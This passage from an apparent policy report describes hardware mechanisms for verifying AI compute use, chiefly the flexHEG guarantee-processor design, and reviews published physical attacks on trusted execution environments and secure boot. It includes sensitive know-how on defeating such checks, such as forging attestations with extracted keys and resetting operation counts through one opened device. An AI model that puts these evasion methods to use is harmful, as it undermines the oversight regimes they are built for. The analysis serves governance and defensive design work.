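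Destroying the die is more experimental. Proposals include a thin reactive layer that burns the chip's surface, acid, and materials that expand and crack the silicon. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a talk at Security BSides Las Vegas, reported eight tests of small explosive charges on an older Nvidia accelerator. Four destroyed the chip, and the others dislodged it, left it intact or had no clear effect. The speaker called the method suitable for immediate deployment. That looks premature, because the speaker left for later work both the link to a tamper sensor and the containment and certification needed to handle and ship such a device without a special licence.

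### Getting 1,200 watts through the wall

Cooling is the hardest constraint on all these designs. An Nvidia B200 can give off 1,200 watts. The four accelerators in a tray would produce 4.8 kilowatts and the 72 in a rack about 86 kilowatts, not counting other parts. Whether the enclosure surrounds a chip, a tray or a rack, the heat has to get out through its wall, and any opening or thin spot that lets heat out is also a weak point an attacker could try.

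One option is to run the wall between the chip and the metal plate that cools it. When power *P* flows through a layer of thickness *t*, area *A* and thermal conductivity *k*, the temperature difference across the layer is

$$\Delta T = \frac{Pt}{kA}$$

Suppose the contact area is 16 square centimetres and the wall is only a tenth of a millimetre thick. An ordinary plastic film, with a thermal conductivity of about 0.2 watts per metre per degree, would need a temperature difference of 375°C to carry 1,200 watts, so the chip would burn out. A material that conducts heat 25 times better would need a difference of 15°C. This is why Petrie and Aarne say that a wall in this position has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. It also has to hold a working sensor.

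The other option is to put the wall around both the chip and its cooler. With air cooling, the wall then needs holes for the airflow. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the holes with metal-coated foam, which lets air through but blocks any straight path for a tool. A radio sensor could monitor the foam's exact shape. But the foam would resist the airflow, so the fans would have to work harder, and moving fans disturb the radio measurements.

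Liquid cooling allows a tighter wall. Pipes could pass through it, perhaps with a similar porous barrier inside them. Alternatively, the liquid inside could circulate in a closed loop and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall, so that no pipe runs from the outside to the chip. Nobody could repair a pump in the inner loop without breaking the enclosure, because it would be sealed in with the accelerators.

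Designers cannot avoid the problem simply by spacing the chips out. Racks such as the NVL72 use liquid cooling so the accelerators can sit close together, which shortens the cables and reduces delay and cost. An enclosure that needed taller, air-cooled trays would lose some of that advantage. Petrie and Aarne offer the foam and the heat exchanger as ideas, without thermal measurements for either.

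### Where to draw the boundary

A larger enclosure is easier to cool and quicker to install, but it contains more hardware that can fail, and each break-in exposes more of it to an attacker. The table compares five sizes of enclosure using the trade-offs that Petrie and Aarne describe.

| Boundary | Attack surface | Maintenance | Speed of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Smallest, and tampering probably takes an ion-beam machine | Staff can replace everything around the chip | Slowest, because the chipmaker has to build it in |
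| Board | Small, with one accelerator inside | Staff replace the whole board | Slow, because each model needs its own design |
| Tray | Larger, with about four accelerators inside | One fault can put four accelerators out of use | Faster, especially with standard tray sizes |
| Rack | Large, with up to 72 accelerators inside | Faults are frequent, so the rack needs spares | Faster again, especially with standard racks |
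| Data centre | Every door, duct and employee | Staff make ordinary repairs under supervision | Fastest, since buildings already have walls and cameras |

The interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 training run give a rough idea of the maintenance problem. There was about one per accelerator every five years, and Meta traced 78 per cent of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware faults. If a quarter of all interruptions required somebody to open the machine, staff would open a tray of four accelerators about once in five years, but a rack of 72 three or four times a year. If nobody could open the rack, it might lose around 18 accelerators in five years.

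A sealed rack would therefore need spare accelerators and a network that can work around failed ones. Petrie and Aarne think working around failures is simpler in the NVL72, where every accelerator connects to central switches, than in the grid that links Google's TPUs, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between its neighbours.

Smaller enclosures also raise the attacker's cost per accelerator. If breaking into an enclosure costs a hypothetical $50,000, that is $50,000 per accelerator when each has its own enclosure, $12,500 when four share one and about $700 when 72 do. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, but that the cost per device is hard to estimate.

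Protecting only the chip leaves other weak points. Data leaving the chip has to be encrypted, or an attacker can read and alter it on the wires outside. An attacker may also take the accelerator apart and rebuild it in another form. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for AI work in data centres, which suggests that such rebuilding can be done at scale. They propose pairing the components, so that each checks the identity of the others and does not run with unfamiliar parts.

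Designers can combine several boundaries. For example, a locked rack around protected chips makes it harder for an attacker to bring tools close to them. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets requirements for guarding AI models, calls for controlled entrances that stop one person from following another through, shielded racks, and accelerators that protect the model even under physical attack. Data would enter and leave the accelerator encrypted.

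That standard is meant for an operator who wants to keep intruders out. Its outer layers would protect a governance mechanism only if inspectors, not the owner, controlled the locks, seals and cameras.

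## The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee design

In the flexHEG design, a small chip called the guarantee processor checks whether the accelerator is keeping to the rules. The chip's design is published, and it sits with the accelerator inside an enclosure meant to keep the owner away from the circuits. FlexHEG is intended for rival states that would struggle to find an inspector they both trusted. The device would do the inspector's work and report only the conclusion, for example that a model took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train.

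Zero-knowledge proofs use mathematics to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In theory, they could replace trusted hardware, but an essay published by IFP, an American think tank, calls such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI, so the design relies on hardware that both sides have checked.

### From the first memo to the 2025 report

David Dalrymple developed the original concept. The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* presents two requirements as setting the idea apart from other proposals. There must be no workable way to bypass the check and keep the device usable, even through highly sophisticated tampering. Decision-makers must also be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. The memo expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025 and argued that checks on the chip would remove the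 need for registers of chips and human inspections.

In an interim report from the same month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) compared a possible design with 18 objectives. They thought most were achievable, but could not say how hard it would be for a state to break the enclosure. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, commissioned the fuller three-part report of April 2025. Dalrymple and his co-author Nora Ammann were working at ARIA when they wrote the interim report, so these assessments come from backers of the idea.

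By 2025, Petrie and colleagues had given up part of the original vision, in which each device would enforce the agreed rules by itself and no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. They give several reasons. A chip used to search software for security flaws cannot tell whether its owner wants to repair them or exploit them. Nobody could justify complete trust in a new device before it had been widely used, so early versions would probably need occasional inspections, and inspectors need a register of owners and locations. Dalrymple had also wanted permanent limits on future rules, but these would require a formal definition of a "backdoor" and a layer of firmware that nobody could ever correct.

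The 2025 version therefore makes enforcement optional. An owner can use the device only to prove claims about past work, or the device can also block work that breaks the rules.

### The 25 requirements

Petrie and Aarne, who wrote the technical part of the 2025 report, list 25 requirements in six groups.

| Aim | Number | What the requirements cover |
|---|---|---|
| Support guarantees about past and future work | 5 | General-purpose logic, access to workload data, accurate time, control over the accelerator, automatic checks |
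| Resist attack | 4 | Remote and physical attacks, protected communication, protected storage |
| Accept authorised updates | 1 | Approval by enough of the agreed parties |
| Contain no backdoors | 3 | No hidden surveillance or control, no deliberate flaws, checks by outsiders |
| Avoid burdening developers | 9 | Cost, power, cooling, racks, network speed, false alarms, reliability, proof of compliance, daily work |
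| Arrive in time | 3 | Large-scale use by 2027, different types of accelerator, installation at short notice |

Some of these requirements conflict. A guarantee processor inside the accelerator die is the hardest to tamper with, but engineers cannot add one at short notice, and outsiders would find it hard to audit.

### Four ways to add it

| Method | Security against the owner | Help needed from the chip designer |
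|---|---|---|
| Integrated hardware | Best, because the signals stay inside the chip or board | Extensive, over several years |
| Retrofitted hardware | Depends on an enclosure that keeps the added part attached | Less, though deeper access to the accelerator takes more |
| Firmware | Signals stay inside the chip, but only its existing protections defend them | Substantial, because the maker has to sign the code |
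| Software in a TEE | Weak against physical attack, and able only to verify | Least, because outsiders can write it |

If the guarantee processor is a separate chip, someone could also divert accelerators from the supply chain before it is attached, and so get unrestricted chips. Putting the processor on the same die as the accelerator prevents this, because both are made together. For separate chips, the interim report suggests pairing each accelerator cryptographically with its guarantee processor, so that the accelerator does not run without that processor.

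Even so, Petrie and colleagues preferred a separate chip in 2024, arguing that states with little visibility into the accelerator's design or supply chain would find a separate chip easier to trust. The 2025 report suggests a compromise for integrated designs, in which the chipmaker puts the guarantee processor in a separate block of the die and publishes only that block's design.

Companies other than the accelerator's designer could supply the firmware, since they make some of the programmable parts in a server. Software needs even less cooperation. In 2025, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were working on signed records of how a developer trained a model. In EQTY's scheme, hardware keys in the CPU and accelerator sign a record of the software first loaded, and a temporary key signs the code and data loaded later. Petrie and Aarne think this could be enough for domestic regulation, where a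 company would struggle to hide a major effort to break it. It would also let engineers develop automatic checks before the dedicated hardware exists.

### What the guarantee processor can read

A processor that checks rules is only as good as its information about the accelerator. The 2025 report lists five sources.

| Source | What it shows | How an owner might falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | The model's structure and current state | Intercept the reading and send back other data |
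| Instructions | The operations sent to the accelerator | Use an accelerator that does something else |
| Network traffic | How accelerators share the work | Send data by a route that the processor does not watch |
| Performance counters | Operations, memory use and traffic | Reset or alter the counters |
| Power use | The level and rough type of activity | Physically alter the supply or the sensor |

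Power readings are hard to falsify without altering the hardware, but they reveal little about the details of a calculation. Memory reveals the most, and Nvidia lets other companies' devices read an accelerator's memory directly, although its confidential computing mode blocked this in 2025. But the data passes through several components on the way, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might replace it with harmless data. Comparing several sources would make cheating harder, because the owner would have to keep all the false readings consistent.

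The guarantee processor could also repeat some of the accelerator's calculations. Petrie and Aarne would like it to match the speed of one of the 192 streaming multiprocessors, the units that do the arithmetic on a Blackwell chip. A much slower processor would still be enough to catch widespread falsification. If 1 per cent of the reported results were wrong, 500 random checks would find at least one wrong result with a probability of 1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or 99.3 per cent.

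This does not solve the problem of false memory readings. An owner who controls what the processor sees could supply both the inputs and the results of a permitted workload. The arithmetic would then be correct but belong to a different job. The 2025 report leaves open how hard this deception would be to keep up while the network traffic remained genuine.

### The interlock

An interlock makes the readings more reliable by putting the guarantee processor in the data path. In the full version, all data and instructions entering the accelerator pass through a buffer that the processor can read. The processor can block anything that breaks the rules and encrypt whatever leaves the enclosure. The accelerator can remain a black box, so its designer needs to share fewer secrets and engineers can adapt the interlock to new models more quickly.

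An interlock also has to keep up with the data passing through it. One built into an H100's memory would have to handle over 20 times as much data as one on the route to the wider network. An interlock might need replacing when accelerators get faster, whereas a device that only takes measurements could stay the same for longer.

Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising place for outside developers to start. Modern cards have programmable processors and encryption circuits, and they can read the accelerator's memory. Data centre operators can swap them for another maker's, as Amazon was doing in its NVL72 racks. Amazon's Nitro cards already use their place on the main data path to separate one cloud customer's work from another's. A server's management module would be easier to replace, but it is off that path, so an owner could more easily feed it false readings. The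 main obstacle is that large cloud companies have their own network hardware and software, which would be costly to replace.

A network card is a weaker interlock than the full version. In an NVL72, the 72 accelerators exchange data over direct links that bypass the card, and they receive instructions from CPUs in the same tray. The card could monitor traffic between racks, but for work inside a rack it would have to rely on memory readings, which an owner may be able to falsify. Because the direct links also run between trays, designers would have to enclose the whole rack or encrypt the links. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption would take about 3 per cent of an H100's computing power.

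### Forming an encrypted cluster

Large workloads run on many accelerators, so the guarantee processors have to identify one another and protect the data that passes between them. Petrie and Aarne describe seven steps:

1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which, giving each device's unique identity.
2. Each guarantee processor lists the devices that it will send data to.
3. It gets their public keys, either from an outside authority that approves the connections or from a table stored locally.
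4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts its outgoing data.
5. It encrypts a copy of the session key with each recipient's public key and sends the copies out.
6. Each recipient decrypts its copy with its own private key and can check that the sender has approval.
7. The recipient loads the session key into the circuit that decrypts incoming data.

Public-key encryption is slow, so the devices use it only to share the session keys. They then encrypt the data with AES-GCM, which is fast and also reveals any alteration.

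If an authority approves connections in step 3, it learns the size of every cluster before work starts and can limit that size by withholding keys. With local tables, the operator reveals less, but the authority loses that control. Either way, any network switch that performs calculations on passing data would need its own guarantee processor, because it has to decrypt the data first.

Each device uses one session key for all its recipients, since AI workloads often send the same data to many accelerators at once. The drawback is that an attacker who breaks into one device gets the session keys of every device that sends data to it. In a cluster of 1,000 devices that all exchange data, the attacker could read anything the other 999 send to anyone in the cluster and forge messages in their names.

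A separate key for each pair of devices would limit the damage to the broken device's own traffic. But the cluster would need 499,500 keys instead of 1,000, and a device sending the same data to everyone would have to encrypt it 999 times. Petrie and Aarne instead suggest that each device occasionally use its private key to sign a summary of what it has sent. The attacker does not have the other devices' private keys, so this would expose forged messages, though only after they had arrived. It would not stop the attacker from reading the traffic.

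If the interlock is too slow to protect everything, it can attach genuine authentication codes to a secret random selection of data blocks and fake ones to the rest. If recipients check one block in 10,000, an attacker who alters a single block will almost certainly go undetected, but one who alters 100,000 has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of doing so. This saves a great deal of encryption work, but anyone on the network can read the data.

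### An example: counting operations across a cluster

Enforcing a limit on training requires counting all the operations that contributed to a model, wherever they took place. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, each accelerator starts with its memory cleared and its count at zero. Whenever it sends data, its interlock attaches a log of every accelerator that could have influenced that data and how many operations each has performed. The receiving interlock adds any new entries to its own log and keeps the higher count for any accelerator already listed.

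The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each kept only a single total, B's would be 3,000, including A's 2,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, A's log shows 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, for a correct total of 3,000. A log covering a million sources would take about 30 megabytes, a small addition to the gigabytes that accelerators normally exchange.

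An owner might try to restart the count by saving a partly trained model and bringing it back as "training data". The device could therefore demand that an auditor approve large amounts of outside data, or hold the data back for a time. With a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and a three-month delay, an owner aiming for 10<sup>27</sup> would need ten runs with nine delays between them, or 27 months of waiting. (Petrie and Aarne count ten delays and get 30 months.)

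The scheme combines the counts reliably, but each count still comes from performance counters, instructions or power readings, with the weaknesses described above.

Checking more complicated rules takes much more data. To tell whether a developer used a particular training method, the guarantee processors would need a record of the operations themselves. Petrie and Aarne put this record at roughly 10 kilobytes a second for each accelerator, or a gigabyte a second for 100,000 of them. No single device could store the whole record for long, so the processors would have to share the analysis. They say this needs significant research, so the hardware could accept new rules long before anyone knew how to check them.

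### Checking for backdoors

A state would also want to know that its rival had not hidden anything in the guarantee processor. The processor can be simpler and slower than the accelerator, so its makers could publish the whole design without revealing the accelerator's trade secrets. Each state could then scan randomly chosen chips and compare their circuits with the published design. As with seals, sampling would find a change made to every chip but could easily miss one made to a few.

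Another option is to run the checks on an FPGA. Its regular structure may make physical changes easier to spot, and anyone can inspect the configuration that engineers load into it. Engineers can also use different configurations that do the same job, so a manufacturer planning to hide a malicious circuit would not know in advance where the sensitive logic would be.

States could also put three guarantee processors from different manufacturers in each device. All three would run the same instructions, and the device would follow any two that agreed. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of being compromised (an invented figure), the chance that at least two were compromised would be about 0.7 per cent. Shared software would make the risks less independent, since one flaw could affect all three. Voting also would not prevent a single compromised processor from leaking the data that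 all three see. Both reports warn that one compromised processor might sabotage the chip.

Other parts of the design address the fear of a remote off-switch. In the 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. The interim report also says the device should never send information out without the owner's permission, and that owners could compile firmware updates from the published source code.

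The accelerator itself would probably still be a proprietary design with billions of transistors. A full interlock can limit what a hidden circuit in the accelerator sends out, but it helps less against deliberate errors in the calculations. Random checks would find frequent errors but could easily miss a few made at important moments.

### If an owner opens the enclosure

Reports on the design became more pessimistic about the enclosure over time. The 2024 memo required that no bypass be possible, the interim report called the threat from states unclear, and by April 2025 Petrie and Aarne thought that states could probably defeat the best enclosures then available. This was a judgement, since they knew of no public break of the devices with the highest US security rating. By their assessment, though, the design could not yet meet its first requirement.

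Petrie and Aarne reply that the device need not be perfect, as long as breaking it costs more than most owners would gain. That works best when the owner has to break every chip, but the operation count, as described, could fail after a single break. An owner could send a partly trained model to one opened device, delete its log, and pass the model to the other accelerators with a count near zero. At 0.1 terabytes a second, transferring a one-terabyte model would take ten seconds. The other devices would accept the model because it came with a valid identity. Designers might treat any large transfer from a device with a low count as unexplained outside data, but the published scheme has no such rule.

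The danger is smaller for an owner who fears discovery, because inspectors might notice that a device had been opened or was missing. Petrie and Aarne's development plan therefore starts with a tamper-evident enclosure and treats protection against an openly hostile state as a possible separate project. So the first devices would be better suited to checking past work than to limiting future use.

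## What laboratory attacks on protected chips have shown

Several of the designs described would build on commercially available parts, such as server processors with TEEs, chips with secure boot, and security modules in tamper-responsive cases. Researchers have defeated examples of all three, in some cases with equipment costing less than $1,000.

### Three attacks on server memory

In autumn 2025, university researchers published three physical attacks on the TEEs in Intel and AMD server processors. A team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, and a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap and TEE.fail. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

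The attacks target three kinds of TEE. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | SGX and SEV-SNP on DDR4 servers | SGX on DDR4 servers | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP on DDR5 servers |
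| Access | The server's motherboard | The server's memory slots | The memory slots and the operating system |
| Equipment | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| What failed | Secrecy and integrity of protected memory | Secrecy of the attestation key | Secrecy of attestation and signing keys |
| Vendor's response | Out of scope (Intel) | Out of scope (Intel) | Out of scope (Intel and AMD), with no fix planned by AMD |

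These processors encrypt what they write to memory, so an interposer captures only encrypted data. However, *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the same weakness in the encryption. Under a given key, identical data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values, which WireTap and TEE.fail use to work out secret keys. Battering RAM redirects the processor's reads and writes, letting the attacker read or replace protected data.

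According to KU Leuven, Intel and AMD had already issued software fixes for BadRAM, a 2024 attack by the team behind Battering RAM. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that the Battering RAM interposer behaves normally until they flip a switch. This is presumably how it gets past the BadRAM fixes.

Earlier work had made such attacks look expensive. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) describes spying on a memory bus, and later researchers, citing that paper, put the price of the equipment at about $170,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes building the equipment from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons. The low price does not include the researchers' time and skill.

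Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that certifies an Intel server's attestations from a machine that Intel's system rated fully up to date. With that key, they could sign false reports on any processor, without any TEE running. One forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs. Chuang and colleagues also recovered signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server chips. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the host's software, but it does not hide the signals on the wires.

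*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) points out that the attack on SGX and TDX also requires control of the kernel, the core of the operating system that manages the hardware. This is an obstacle for a thief with a few minutes in a server room, but not for the chip's owner, who installs the operating system.

### What TEE.fail implies for Nvidia's attestation

A customer who rents an Nvidia accelerator in confidential mode checks two signed reports, one from the CPU about the protected virtual machine and one from the accelerator about itself (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). The software that requests the accelerator's report runs inside the virtual machine, so the customer relies on the CPU's report to know that this software can be trusted.

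Chuang and colleagues broke this link by forging the CPU's report and presenting an Nvidia report from a different computer as their own. They then passed Nvidia's attestation while running two applications, including a front end for a language model, without TEE protection. The Nvidia report was genuine, and the team did not need to extract any key from an Nvidia chip.

Extracting the CPU's key matters most for mechanisms that report workloads. The signed training records that EQTY Lab was developing rely on hardware keys in both the CPU and the accelerator to authenticate the software. An owner who had extracted the CPU's key could sign a record of one training run while carrying out another. A licence check in the accelerator's firmware does not use the CPU's key, so TEE.fail does not affect it directly. A guarantee processor that signed reports with its own key would also avoid this weakness.

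Researchers working on attestation for AI still tend to assume that nobody tampers with the hardware. *PAL\*M* (2026) proposes a way to attest to properties of large generative models, which is close to what a verification agreement would need. Its threat model covers an adversary who controls the host machine's software but excludes attackers who put devices on the memory bus or swap accelerators.

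### Published research on Nvidia's own protections

The most thorough outside study of Nvidia's confidential computing is *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), from IBM Research and Ohio State University. Most of the H100's firmware is closed and Nvidia publishes few specifications, so the researchers had to study the chip by monitoring its exchanges with its drivers and comparing these with Nvidia's patents.

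Researchers found several layers of protection in Nvidia's H100. Each chip has a unique identity key that Nvidia burns in during manufacture, and the evidence suggests that only one security processor can read it. The chip derives a second key from the identity key and measurements of its firmware, then uses it to sign attestation reports. At start-up, a separate processor checks Nvidia's signature on the next piece of firmware before running it.

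The team then tested whether someone who controls the host machine could read or alter the data passing between the CPU and the accelerator. The chip encrypted the contents of commands but left much of the surrounding information readable, including the markers that show which command comes next. By changing those markers, an attacker might reorder, repeat or drop commands, which the team calls a partial loss of integrity. Confidential mode hid most of the chip's control registers, but 1,042 fields still returned values, and nobody outside Nvidia knows what all of them do. The researchers did not extract a key or load unsigned firmware, and they reported their findings to Nvidia's security team.

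The study assumes an attacker who is outside the virtual machine and trying to get in. In a governance scheme, the chip's owner may also control the virtual machine, and would be trying to deceive a verifier or remove a limit. The study is useful here mainly because it describes what such an owner would have to defeat. It also shows how little an outsider can check, since even the order in which some of the security processors start is hidden inside the chip.

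The 2025 interposers fit into memory slots, but an accelerator's high-bandwidth memory has no slot because it sits in the same package as the die. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Nvidia's H100 leaves both this memory and the direct links to other accelerators unencrypted, while the B100 encrypts both. To read the H100's memory, an attacker would need to get into the package without destroying it. The encryption on newer chips should help, though the server processors that TEE.fail defeated also encrypted their memory.

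Researchers have successfully used injected firmware to attack the TEE of Arm's Mali graphics processors. *FAARM* (2025) describes the attack, called MOLE, as the first practical demonstration of its kind. The control processor on these chips accepted its firmware without checking a signature, so an attacker who controlled the machine's privileged software could install a malicious version. That version could leak protected data or silently change an AI model's output. *FAARM* proposes adding the missing signature check. Nvidia's chips already have one, so MOLE shows what depends on the check but provides little evidence of how hard it is to bypass.

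### An open test of secure boot

In August 2024, Raspberry Pi invited the public to attack the secure boot of its RP2350, a microcontroller (a small computer on a single chip) with circuits that detect voltage disturbances. Chipmakers rarely do this. The company offered $10,000 to the first person to retrieve a secret from the chip's one-time-programmable memory. Nobody had claimed the prize after a month, so the company doubled it and extended the deadline to the end of the year.

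Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports four successful contest entries, and a team the company hired found a fifth attack. All five attacks required physical access to the chip.

| Class of attack | What failed | Raspberry Pi's response |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbing the power to the one-time memory | The chip misread its security settings and allowed debugging | No remedy at first, then a new chip revision |
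| Disturbing the chip's supply voltage | The chip ran unsigned code | A setting that turns off the vulnerable feature, then the new revision |
| Laser pulses on the exposed silicon | The signature check passed for unsigned code | No remedy at first, then the new revision |
| Electromagnetic pulses (the hired team) | The lock on the one-time memory failed | Settings that also disable firmware updates by USB, then the new revision |
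| Imaging with a focused ion beam | Stored bits became readable, though only as combined pairs | Advice to store secrets in a form that hides each pair's value |

Elektor, an electronics magazine, lists the first four flaws among those that the new revision fixed. Chips already sold keep the old circuits.

After the challenge, Raspberry Pi lowered its estimates of how hard it is to inject several faults reliably, how well its detectors work, and how much a laser attack costs. These findings weaken assumptions behind proposed defences, such as Petrie and Aarne's suggestion to repeat the signature check so that an attacker has to disturb the chip several times. Repeating the check should still help, but the designer would need to measure by how much.

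Designers had also considered antifuse memory one of the safest places for a key. IOActive, the security company behind the ion-beam attack, believes its method applies to all such memory, though it tested only the RP2350. The attack matters for a chip's private identity key, but not for public keys.

In its second challenge, the company offered $20,000 for a side-channel attack on its hardened encryption software. Nobody had won after almost six months, so the organisers removed one of the defences, according to *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026). Halfacree (2026) reported that they also extended the deadline to 30 April.

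### An intact case with a flaw in its software

The IBM 4758, a much older example, was a card costing about $4,000 that held encryption keys for banks inside a tamper-resistant case with backup batteries. It was the first such device to pass evaluation at the highest level of the US government's FIPS 140-1 standard, according to the University of Cambridge's pages on the attack.

*Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* (Clayton and Bond, 2001) describes how two Cambridge researchers extracted keys from the device without tampering with its case. They exploited flaws in the commands that IBM's banking software accepted. The software should have required at least two people to combine their permissions before any sensitive operation, but the attack let one insider with limited permissions export the keys alone. It took about 20 minutes of access to the device, according to the announcement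 that aleph1 (2001) posted to a security mailing list. The equipment cost $995, according to a passage that IsraelRT (2001) reposted.

IBM replied that the coprocessor itself remained secure, and the two researchers agreed that the fault was in the software running on it. IBM released a corrected version in February 2002. At the time, the Cambridge researchers knew of no physical attack that would reveal the card's keys.

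A guarantee processor would be exposed in the same way. It has to accept licences, updates and attestation requests from outside its enclosure, and an error in handling any of them could give the owner access without triggering any tamper sensor.

### Attacks outside the vendor's threat model

Intel and AMD do not dispute that the memory attacks work. Intel accepts that interposers can be used against SGX attestation keys. Intel (2025) announced that TEE.fail did not change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gave the same reason for planning no mitigation. According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia's threat model is broader in one respect, because it covers attackers who tamper with the traffic between the CPU and the accelerator. It excludes more sophisticated physical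 attacks, such as opening the package to probe the wires inside.

This position is reasonable when the operator guards the servers. The Ritual employee points out that an outsider would have to get an interposer past armed guards and biometric checks, fit it to a live server and retrieve the data, which would be hard to do without leaving traces or alerting a whistleblower.

Physical security does not slow down an owner, who controls it. The blockchain networks that Chuang and colleagues attacked resemble a governance regime in that anyone with a valid attestation can join, and the person running the machine may want to cheat. One of these networks, Secret, gave every validating node the same master key. The researchers extracted a single node's private key and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the confidential data of the entire network.

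Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors by updating their microcode, their lowest-level code. An older version of SGX for personal computers resisted this class of attack because its encryption varied with every write, but Intel has discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. *TEE Anchor* therefore considers waiting for robust hardware fixes unrealistic as of 2026.

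Most proposed remedies try to establish where the machine is. Chuang and colleagues suggest that users could accept attestations only from particular processors known to be in secure buildings. Intel has published a scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which the operator signs a statement that it controls a given machine. A signature from a reputable company is valuable to a cloud customer, but it gives very little assurance to a regulator who suspects that company. An inspector would have to seal the machine and sign instead, and the seal would then provide much of the protection that the TEE was supposed to provide.

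### Secrets that can be reused and attacks that must be repeated

These attacks differ in how much of the work an owner would have to repeat on each chip.

| Attack | What the attacker can reuse | What the attacker must repeat |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap and TEE.fail | One server's attestation key, which can sign reports on any machine | Nothing, until the verifier revokes that key |
| TEE.fail on the Secret network | A master key shared by all validating nodes | Nothing, until the network replaces the key |
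| Battering RAM | Any keys found in the server's memory | Fitting an interposer to each server whose memory the attacker wants to read or change |
| RP2350 fault attacks | The method, and any secret that several chips share | The physical work on each chip |
| MOLE | A malicious firmware file | Taking control of each machine's software |
| IBM 4758 | The bank's keys | A session with each device that holds different keys |

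A stolen attestation key is most useful where the verifier does not know how many machines to expect. A register of chips limits the damage. If the register ties each accelerator to its server, an owner who has declared 10,000 accelerators in servers of eight needs the keys of all 1,250 servers to falsify the reports from every accelerator.

Attacks on secure boot threaten limits on use more directly, but a fault injected at start-up affects only that start-up unless the attacker uses it to make a permanent change. Otherwise, an owner of thousands of accelerators might have to leave fault-injection equipment attached to every board or repeat the attack at each restart.

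### What a demonstration cannot establish

A laboratory attack has to work only once. Raspberry Pi's prize rewarded people for retrieving a secret, regardless of how much they spent or how many chips they ruined. Marius Muench, who found the voltage attack, described months of work with many dead ends. Someone following the published method would need much less time, but nobody has shown how much less, or how often the attack would fail on a new chip.

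The same gap affects estimates for TEE.fail. Schneier's post gives three minutes for the attack, and the Ritual employee's gives about 15. At 15 minutes each, 1,250 servers would take one person 313 hours, or about eight weeks. This assumes that every server behaves like the one in the laboratory and that fitting the interposer never damages anything. The work could take several times longer and still be manageable for a large company.

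Results from small chips may not carry over to accelerator boards. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) notes that the RP2350 challenge used a test board that made the chip's power and clock lines easier to reach. An accelerator is more crowded, with memory beside the die, dense wiring and a cooler. Gu and colleagues expect that opening such a package would often destroy the chip, but they did not test this. Measuring how often attacks on accelerators succeed would require trials on accelerators that also count the failures.

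The absence of a published attack is weak evidence too. No one had defeated the RP2350 after its first month, but four people or teams had done so by the end of the year. Outside researchers usually choose targets they can afford and are allowed to write about, and ruining a $30,000 accelerator is expensive.

States with their own semiconductor laboratories do not publish what they can do. Published attacks show only the minimum these states can do, since an intelligence agency can do anything a hobbyist can do with $1,000. A contest with a $20,000 prize tests a chip against a very small fraction of the resources of the most ambitious state operations, for which RAND assumes a budget of $1 billion.

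## How far the prototypes got

The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* set the end of 2025 as the target for demonstrating and documenting prototypes. It rated the parts of the design between 2 and 6 on the technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 (researchers have observed only the basic principles) to 9 (the system has proved itself in use). The aim was to bring every part to at least level 7, which roughly means that a prototype works in its intended conditions.

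The memo divides the device into four layers: a secure processor that checks the rules, inputs for monitoring the accelerator, tamper sensors with a way to disable the chip, and a power source that keeps the protections working when the machine is unplugged. It does not cover securing chips in transit between factories.

No published account of this work describes a device with all four layers, either at the end of 2025 or since. Supporters' plans had already implied a date later than 2025. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne still listed the enclosure, the guarantee processor, the record of computations and the automatic checks as four projects to be done before joining them together. The same year, Longview Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, looked for founders of a research group that would produce working flexHEG devices within two to three years, so in 2027 at the earliest.

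Several teams have made or tested separate parts. For most of these, the only description comes from the people who built them.

### Devices and software that record what a chip does

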